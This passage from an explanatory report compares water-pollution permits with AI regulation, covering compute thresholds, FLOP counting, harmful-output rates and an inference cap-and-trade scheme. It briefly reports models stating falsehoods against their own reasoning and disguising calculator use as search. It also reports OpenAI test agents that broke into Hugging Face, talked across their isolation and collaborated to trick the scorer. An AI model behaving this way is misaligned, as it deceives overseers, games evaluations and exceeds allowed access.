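- how long the pollutant takes to reach the water;
- how far it travels;
- what kind of material it travels through;
- how much it is diluted or chemically changed on the way;
- how much of what left the point source reaches the water;
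- how, or over what area, it enters the water;
- how far it keeps its specific identity.

Time and distance will usually matter most, but the Court gave no cut-off for either. A pipe that ends a few feet from the sea clearly needs a permit. If it ends 50 miles away and the pollutants arrive many years later, mixed with much other material, it probably doesn't. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the test gave dischargers no clear guidance.

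In January 2021 EPA issued guidance that added an eighth factor, the design and performance of the discharger's system, but withdrew the guidance that September. A trial court applied the Supreme Court's test to Maui in 2021 and ruled that the county needed a permit. Researchers had put dye into some of the wells, and the first of it emerged in the ocean after 84 days. The Maui case was therefore fairly clear, but an operator with a slower or more scattered flow may need expensive studies to learn whether the permit system applies.

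### San Francisco and the quality of the ocean

San Francisco has a permit for its Oceanside sewage plant, which discharges into the Pacific. Rain and sewage share the city's pipes, as they do in part of Washington, D.C., and the pipes can overflow in a heavy storm. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the permit was 300 pages long and that, according to the city, it already detailed the steps for controlling the discharge.

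The permit also barred the plant from contributing to any violation of water quality standards and from creating pollution as California law defines it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court limits EPA authority in San Francisco sewage dispute*. Neither prohibition specified what the city had to do. The federal appeals court for the western states upheld both, reasoning that EPA could impose any limitation needed to meet the standards, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *City & County of San Francisco v. EPA* (2025).

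In the earlier worked example, the sewage plant could stay within its limit of 40.7 pounds a day and still break a term like this. If farms upstream doubled their runoff, the river would exceed its standard, and the plant's ordinary discharge would contribute to the violation. The operator might learn of this only after someone tested the river.

The Supreme Court struck down both terms by five votes to four in March 2025. It held that EPA may not make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water that receives its discharge (SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* summarises the votes and holding). Writing for the majority, Justice Alito called the terms "end-result" requirements. He argued that a limitation "necessary to meet" a standard has to be a rule that leads to the standard being met, not an order to meet it. He also pointed out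 that in 1972 Congress had abandoned a system that required officials to trace a river's pollution back to a polluter.

Alito also relied on the Act's protection for companies that comply with their permits, which would be worth little if a company could break its permit without knowing it. He further relied on the Act's lack of any method for dividing blame among several plants that discharge into the same water. In the summary given by Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win*, a discharger could face penalties after doing everything in its power to prevent pollution.

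EPA said it should not have to work out what the city needed to do. Alito answered that EPA had the expertise and resources to do so, and that regulators routinely used end-result terms, "not just when a permit holder has failed to provide necessary information".

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by the Court's three liberal justices, dissented from this part of the ruling. She noted that the Act authorises "any" limitation necessary to meet water quality standards (Los Angeles Times, 2025). She argued that, in ordinary English, a limitation can set a result and leave the recipient to work out how to achieve it (quoted in Ballotpedia, *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). For example, a landlord can forbid tenants to keep the neighbours awake without specifying how loudly they may play music.

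Barrett's reading fits the word better, but the majority has a good answer where many dischargers share the same water. The operator of a sewage plant can't tell from the plant's own measurements whether someone else has used up the river's capacity, whereas a tenant can usually tell how much noise he is making.

### What a permit may still require

Eight justices rejected San Francisco's broader argument that every limit based on water quality must restrict the amount or content of the discharge itself. EPA can still set numeric limits on a discharge, and it can also require a plant to build storage for stormwater, follow particular operating practices or test the sea after an overflow.

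Limits on toxic units probably survive too, though the Court did not rule on them. They set a result without saying how to reach it, but the plant can check that result itself with a laboratory test of its own waste water. A permit that forbade the plant to contribute to toxic conditions in the river would be much more vulnerable.

The ruling affects permits written by states as well as those written by EPA, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025). Regulators who relied on an end-result term as a backstop now need to replace it with numeric limits or specific steps, which they can do when a permit comes up for renewal. States may also be able to keep similar terms under their own laws, because the Clean Water Act generally allows them to be stricter than the federal government.

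Replacing the terms takes information that regulators may not have. To set a numeric limit for each plant, they have to calculate how much pollution the water can take and how much each source adds. States put off this work for twenty years under section 303(d). Barrett warned that EPA might delay or deny permits while it gathered this information, and a town without a permit cannot lawfully discharge its sewage.

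## Training compute as the quantity counted, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers cannot test how dangerous an AI model is before it exists, so since 2023 those who want to single out the most powerful models have mostly relied on training compute as a surrogate. Laws in the European Union, California and New York use it to decide which models and developers come under special rules, but do not limit it. A few draft agreements would forbid training above a fixed number of operations.

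### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to build a model. Anyone who has a data set, an algorithm or a finished model can copy it at almost no cost, which makes all three hard to control. Computation needs chips, and chips are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out four properties that make compute attractive to a regulator:

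- It is *detectable*, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity.
- It is *excludable*, because a government can stop someone from getting chips.
- It is *quantifiable*, because developers can measure and report it and others can check the figure.
- Its supply is *concentrated*, because a small number of companies dominate the design of the chips, their manufacture and the machines that print circuits on them.

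A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, as the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. A high threshold spares universities and small companies, which can't afford that many operations.

All these advantages come from the hardware and would be the same even if the finished model were harmless. Sastry and colleagues accepted that compute alone does not determine what a model can do. They listed better algorithms and small, specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their approach.

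### Counting the operations

During training, a language model makes a *forward pass* for each token of text, in which it predicts the next token. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A *backward pass* then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives

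6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) recommends this formula for some models and describes a second method based on hardware. In the second method, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 20,000 of them would need about 105 days to train the model in the example. An auditor who knows how many chips a company used and for how long can use one method to check the other.

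The formula works for *dense* models, which use every parameter to process every token. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If 50 billion of the 500 billion parameters were active for each token, training on the same text would take only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula also leaves out much of what developers now do. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from them takes another six. Developers also train on *synthetic data*, text that a model has written, and may discard most of it. The table adds these activities and an invented figure for failed experiments to the example, and shows how the EU's guidelines and the two American state laws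 treat each.

| Activity | FLOP | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 30 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁵ | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning with 5 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁵ | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data, 10 trillion tokens written and 1 trillion kept | 1 × 10²⁵ | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 5 × 10²⁵ | Not counted | Not mentioned |

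The basic formula puts the model's training compute just below 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in both states. Counting reinforcement learning raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. Under the EU's rules the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, and it would be 1.7 × 10²⁶ if the experiments were also counted.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, because the developer had to generate all of the data to find the good part. It leaves out computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it, such as research into more efficient training. This omission is large, because final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The Commission also leaves out safety tests, so developers are not penalised for testing more.

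Number format complicates the count further. Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or with shorter ones, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, so two developers who train on the same chips for the same time can report totals that differ by a factor of two.

Providers may use any method to estimate training compute that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that there is no agreed standard way to measure training compute. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested formal technical standards for these models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research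 service keeps up to date.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, a new order in June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government access to models before release.

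The EU's AI Act has two thresholds for training compute. At the lower one, about 10²³ FLOP, a developer must document its model and have a copyright policy. The Commission based this threshold on eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, took more compute than one six times its size because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

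Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can contest this classification, and the Commission can apply it to models below the threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

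California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The text archived by AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the training threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

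New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. This is the closest of these rules to a discharge permit, since operating without the document is illegal, but the statement lists a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts and sets no limits.

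None of these laws becomes stricter as compute rises past the threshold, so a developer that trained a model with 10²⁸ FLOP would have the same duties as one that had just crossed it. The EU can take a model off the market only because of the risks it poses or because its developer broke the rules, not because training used too much compute.

### Proposals for a ceiling

Other proposals would forbid the training itself. *Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that the campaigner Andrea Miotti helped to write, would ban AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10²¹. The ban would also cover possession and use, which would outlaw many existing models. Governments would review the ceiling at least once a year because dangerous systems will take less compute to build as algorithms improve.

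The draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, so a literal reading would leave most of their computation uncounted. SB 53 avoids this problem by counting any "integer or floating-point operations".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms people at most or all tasks, until someone can build it safely. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training runs. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor them. People could keep using existing models and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP.

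A ceiling of 10²⁴ is well below current practice. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it describes that model as only near the frontier. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. MIRI does not regard today's leading models as dangerous enough to need a ban, and gives several reasons for setting the number below them anyway:

- Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take.
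- Today's models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.
- An agreement might take a year or two to come into force, and in that time developers would learn to do more with each operation.

MIRI acknowledges that setting the number so low makes enforcement harder, because inspectors can notice a run on 100,000 chips much more easily than one on 1,000.

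The physicist Anthony Aguirre also wants to prevent superintelligence but would set the ceiling a thousand times higher. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation that goes into any model output. A second limit would restrict how fast a finished model can run to 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre would enforce both limits partly through the chips, which could require a new licence after each block of computation.

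| Rule or proposal | FLOP | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, upper level | 10²⁵ | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, and a filed statement from large developers |
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban |
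| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Ban |

MIRI's and Aguirre's ceilings on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand, which shows how little the evidence narrows down a safe number. Both ceilings apply to one model at a time, so a developer could train a hundred models just below the limit, much as a chemical plant under a technology-based limit may release more mercury if it makes more chlorine. The 2026 proposals to cap a company's share of compute would address its total compute directly.

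### How well compute predicts ability

The main evidence that a model's ability rises with training compute comes from *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They relate compute to *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data in the right proportions, so a company can use small runs to predict the loss of a large one.

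Abilities don't always rise so smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. Small versions could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from how people score the tests. If a test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. The article replies that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong.

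Whichever side is right, a regulator will find it hard to set a ceiling. Loss doesn't show what a model can do in the world, as MIRI points out, so someone has to connect it to a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software. Researchers can connect loss or compute to test scores, but it is hard to make a test that matches the real task. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both have been improving rapidly.

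### How a fixed ceiling loosens

MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year, but says more recent data suggest a much faster trend. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of f each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP achieves what originally took C × fᵗ FLOP. The table applies this to a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column assumes f = 10 to show the effect of a much faster trend.

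| Years after the ceiling starts | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |

If training efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, it takes a little over four years before a legal training run can match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP when the ceiling began. If it improves by a factor of 10, it takes two years. These are extrapolations, and an improvement may help with some tasks and not others. A ceiling might also slow efficiency gains by leaving researchers with less compute for experiments, or speed them up by giving researchers a stronger reason to save compute.

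Governments would have to lower the ceiling at the same rate to keep it equally strict. At a factor of 3 per year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. The same chips would reach the lower ceiling in nine days, and MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably find so few chips.

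MIRI proposes restricting research into better algorithms as well. Inspectors would check that approved runs used only methods that existed before the agreement. This could bring the factor much closer to 1, but it means controlling ideas, which are easy to copy and hard to detect. Sastry and colleagues recommended compute because hardware doesn't have these problems.

The compute used to train notable models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, so a fixed threshold for triggering duties covers more models each year. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the EU's threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had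 not committed to doing so, even though observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. The real numbers may be higher, because Epoch AI can't estimate the compute used for a model if its developer discloses too little.

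The compute threshold may have to rise or fall over time, depending on its purpose. California's definition is meant to keep up with the "frontier of artificial intelligence development", which points to a higher threshold as developers use more compute. A state department must recommend any changes to the definition by January 2027 and every year after that. The Miotti treaty and MIRI aim to prevent AI from reaching a certain level of ability, which points to a lower threshold.

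### Ability that the training count leaves out

A developer can transfer some of a large model's ability to a small one by training the small model on the large one's answers, a method called *distillation*. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 5 trillion tokens, and the developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Writing the text takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small model takes 6 × 10²³, a total of 5.6 × 10²⁴. The EU does not count the compute that went into training the large model, so the small model's count is below 10²⁵ FLOP. If the text were publicly available, the EU would count only the 6 × 10²³ used for training the small model.

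New York's legislators tried to close this gap with a Senate bill that originally covered models made by distillation as well as those above 10²⁶ FLOP, provided they had cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS suggests that the legislators dropped the distillation clause because other techniques might also produce small but powerful models. A Michigan bill would count money instead of operations. It would cover developers that spent over $5 million on compute for a model and $100 million on all their models in the past year, so the count would include some of the experiments behind a cheap final run.

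A model can also do better if it uses more computation for each answer, for example by writing out long chains of reasoning first. If it writes 75,000 tokens to reach an answer instead of 750, it uses about a hundred times as much computation. The answer may be much better, but the training compute is the same. MIRI lists the effects of inference compute and of later training among the main uncertainties in using FLOP to predict ability. Of the three proposed ceilings, only Aguirre's also sets a limit on running the model.

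### A first filter or a cap

Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, "which is then a proxy for risk". Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure harm, because a small model built for one dangerous purpose may do more damage than a large general one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI bill, in September 2024, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but imposes much lighter duties. The law also states that smaller developers' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that California may then need further legislation.

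Defenders of thresholds largely accept these criticisms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and that governments should keep updating it. Regulators can then test the models above the threshold and decide what to do about each one. If a model above the threshold is harmless, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, but the EU can designate such a model individually. California considered a weaker version of this power and dropped it, which leaves its law more exposed to Newsom's objection.

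This defence doesn't work for a ceiling, because no further test follows a ban. If the number is too low, people lose useful models that would have been safe, and if it is too high, the ban permits the model it was meant to prevent. A regulator also can't limit the harmful thing itself, as the judge told EPA to do at Accotink Creek, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before its developer has trained it.

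MIRI's ceiling would not qualify as a surrogate in a water permit, because nobody can yet show that it would prevent the harm. MIRI describes the ceiling as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins.

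## Counting and capping what deployed systems put out, 2025 to 2026

Once a model is in use, its developer can observe what it does instead of predicting it. OpenAI can record every answer ChatGPT sends from its servers, much as a factory can sample its waste at the outfall. A regulator could therefore try to limit harmful answers instead of the compute used to produce them. Developers of models that anyone can download and run can't monitor answers this way, because they never see them.

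### Volume times rate

The number of harmful answers a system gives in a day is

load = volume × rate

where volume is the number of prompts and rate is the share of answers that are harmful. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion prompts a day, a figure that OpenAI confirmed, according to TechRound. If one answer in a million is harmful, that makes 2,500 harmful answers a day.

Message volume can grow quickly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. The table compares a limit of one harmful answer per million with a limit of 2,500 a day.

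| Prompts a day | Harmful answers allowed at 1 per million | Rate needed to stay within 2,500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 2,500 | 1 per million |
| 3.75 billion | 3,750 | 0.67 per million |
| 5 billion | 5,000 | 0.5 per million |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 0.25 per million |

The limit on the rate works like the mercury limit per tonne of chlorine, which lets a plant release more mercury if it produces more chlorine. A developer could also dilute its rate. Adding 2.5 billion harmless automated prompts a day, such as requests for weather summaries, would halve the rate without changing the number of harmful answers.

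The limit on total harmful answers works like a wasteload allocation. A developer can't meet it by diluting harmful answers with harmless ones, but could meet it by turning customers away. If a billion prompts moved from a developer with a rate of one harmful answer per million to a competitor with a rate of three per million, the harmful answers to those prompts would rise from 1,000 to 3,000.

### The condition of the users

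OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

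ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). At that size, 0.15% of users would be about 1.5 million people a week.

These figures describe the people who write to ChatGPT, not its answers, so they are more like a measurement of the sewage entering a treatment plant than of the water leaving it. Many of these people were presumably in distress before they opened the app. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish the rate of such answers in ordinary use before or after the update.

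Without that rate, nobody outside the company can work out the load. If 0.05% of 2.5 billion daily messages show signs of suicidal thinking, that is 1.25 million messages a day. A 1% failure rate would mean 12,500 unsatisfactory answers a day, and 9%, the failure rate on OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, would mean 112,500.

Rare events are also hard to detect reliably. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and wrongly flag 9,999 who are healthy. Even experts who read the same answer may disagree. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

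### Harmful answers per 100,000

In June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which comes closer to a measurement at the outfall. They sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking from two weeks in March. Another OpenAI model then checked answers from the sample for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The last column of the table multiplies five of the resulting rates by 2.5 billion answers a day.

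| Kind of answer | Per 100,000 answers | At 2.5 billion answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| States as fact something its own written reasoning indicates is untrue | 322.3 | 8.1 million |
| Sexual content that OpenAI forbids | 110.2 | 2.8 million |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 398,000 |
| Reinforces delusions, mania or paranoia | 5.2 | 130,000 |
| Gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 92,500 |

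The daily totals are only illustrative because the sample covers only part of what OpenAI puts out. It leaves out customers on the Enterprise plan, software that connects to the models directly, the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. A factory that tested only one of its pipes would have the same difficulty reporting its total discharge.

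For the typical category, the rates also varied more from week to week under one model than they changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may reflect adjustments OpenAI made after release. A limit would therefore need an averaging period, like the one in the mercury limit. Otherwise, a developer could exceed it in an unusual week without having changed anything.

Setting a limit before a model's release requires a forecast of how often the model will produce the output being limited. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues made such forecasts by taking recent conversations, replacing the old model's last answer with one written by the new model, and grading the new answers. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use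 a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, behaviour just below that level could occur nearly 12,500 times a day. The example of one harmful answer per million is five times rarer, and a sample of 700,000 answers would have about a 50% chance of containing none.

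### Test scores are a different quantity

Developers more often publish failure rates on tests, in the *system cards* that report on a new model's safety and capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its main safety tests consist of cases that earlier models handled badly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI also runs these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in deployment, which is like sampling wastewater before the last stage of treatment.

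A model's failure rate on tests can be far from its rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 1.3% of OpenAI's difficult self-harm tests, or 1,300 per 100,000, about 350 times its rate in use. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on tests for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. In 27 such comparisons by Williams and colleagues, the tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in use only 16 times. A permit based on test scores could therefore reward a developer whose model had become worse in use.

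Anthropic's system cards report similar tests. Claude Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to 97.84% of harmful requests, 1.4 percentage points lower than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to its system card. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models".

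Converting such a score into a load requires knowing what share of prompts are harmful requests. If that share were one in 10,000, a system with 2.5 billion prompts a day would receive 250,000 harmful requests a day. At a failure rate of 2.16%, it would give 5,400 harmful answers a day. The developer has some control over the failure rate, but the share of harmful requests depends largely on the users.

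### Who can check the figures?

A water inspector may enter a chemical plant and take a sample. Giving outsiders access to private conversations is harder, so OpenAI itself chose the sample, defined the categories and supplied the model that graded the answers.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could do without the private data. They had newer OpenAI models generate new answers to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. They then graded the answers and compared the results with the rates in actual use. The estimates were typically within about a factor of three, so an outsider could probably tell a rate of 3 per 100,000 from a rate of 30, but not from a rate of 6.

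For the kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about a tool's results or about having completed a task, the method's errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. Sheahan and Carroll also needed OpenAI's private data to find out how accurate the public data were. An outsider who repeats the exercise with another company's model has no private data to compare against.

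Social media companies face the same question of trust. Meta's *prevalence* figures estimate, from the company's own sample of views, how many of every 10,000 views on Facebook are of content that breaks its rules. The figures count views because one post can reach millions of people, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has one reader.

The AI laws of the EU, California and New York require developers to report each serious incident, rather than an incident rate. Reporting usually depends on the developer noticing the incident and deciding that it qualifies. Outsiders may never learn of an incident that a developer misses or conceals, unless a victim or an employee comes forward. None of these laws limits how many incidents a developer may have.

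### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used an unsanctioned message board. Agents worked together for days on ways to trick the program that scored the test.

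The agents were running inside OpenAI and not answering customers, so a count of harmful answers in ChatGPT would have missed them. Including them would have made little difference to the rate. ChatGPT receives about 17.5 billion prompts a week. If one answer per million were harmful, that would be 17,500 harmful answers. If the regulator counted each of the 1,200 agents as one more harmful answer, the rate would rise to 1.07 per million, a change that would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

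An average counts each output as a separate small discharge, but much of the danger here came from how the agents' actions combined. A milder version of the problem can arise in ordinary chats, where OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be "spread across messages". A grader that checks one answer at a time may miss them.

According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI isolated its agents more strictly after the break-in and extended its monitoring, which now alerts staff who can stop an agent's work. These measures resemble the operating practices that a water permit can require alongside its numeric limits. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents systematically. The Decoder reports that METR would like independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

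### A cap on inference

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Bornstein and Bedi, is the one detailed proposal to cap inference compute. Every company above a certain size would receive free annual allowances for the power it uses to serve customers. It could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty if it used more power than its allowances covered.

The proposal exempts training because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computation would damage research. They prefer to cap inference because it brings in much of the companies' revenue and causes a large share of AI's emissions. They would give the allowances away because companies might otherwise move abroad to avoid paying for them.

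A regulator could base the allowances on past use:

A = γ × H

Here A is the company's allowance, H is its past use, and γ (gamma) is a fraction below 1. A company that used 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in the base year would receive 90 GWh if γ were 0.9. This method favours whoever used most before the cap began, and Bornstein and Bedi consider it weaker at encouraging investment in efficient technology. They prefer a benchmark:

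A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, which would be counted in FLOP. B is the benchmark, the power an efficient company needs for each unit of output. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator could lower for a company that runs on fossil fuels or has broken the rules.

Suppose two developers each perform 100 units of computation a year and the benchmark is 1 GWh per unit, so each receives 100 GWh. The first has efficient chips and needs only 80. The second needs 120 and buys the spare 20 from the first, so together they use 200 GWh. Connecticut sewage plants buy nitrogen credits from one another in much the same way.

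The benchmark does not fix that total, however. If both developers doubled their computation, the formula would give them a combined 400 GWh, and the regulator would have to halve the benchmark to keep the total at 200 GWh. Despite its name, this version of the proposal works more like the mercury limit per tonne than like a cap on the river's load.

Another problem with counting output in FLOP is that the formula rewards chips that use less power per operation but not models that need fewer operations. A developer that learned to give the same answers with half the computation would be counted as producing half the output, and its allowance would eventually fall by half too. Yet the proposal's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did more with less computation while American export rules restricted its access to chips. Counting answers instead of FLOP would reward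 both kinds of saving.

### Why firms would use less compute, if they would

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less compute under their system, given a simple model of what companies want. A company benefits from compute because its models make fewer errors, but each unit costs money. Its payoff without a cap is

u = −1/xᵏ − a × x

where x is the compute it uses, a is the cost per unit, and k describes how fast errors fall as compute rises. The company does best when x = (k/a)^(1/(k + 1)). If k is 1 and a is 0.01, it uses 10 units.

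Now suppose companies can trade allowances at a price b per unit. Each unit the company uses is one it cannot sell, so its true cost rises from a to a + b, and the best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1)). At a price of 0.03, the company cuts its use from 10 units to 5. The size of its allowance makes no difference to this choice:

| Allowance | Compute used | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | Buys 1 |
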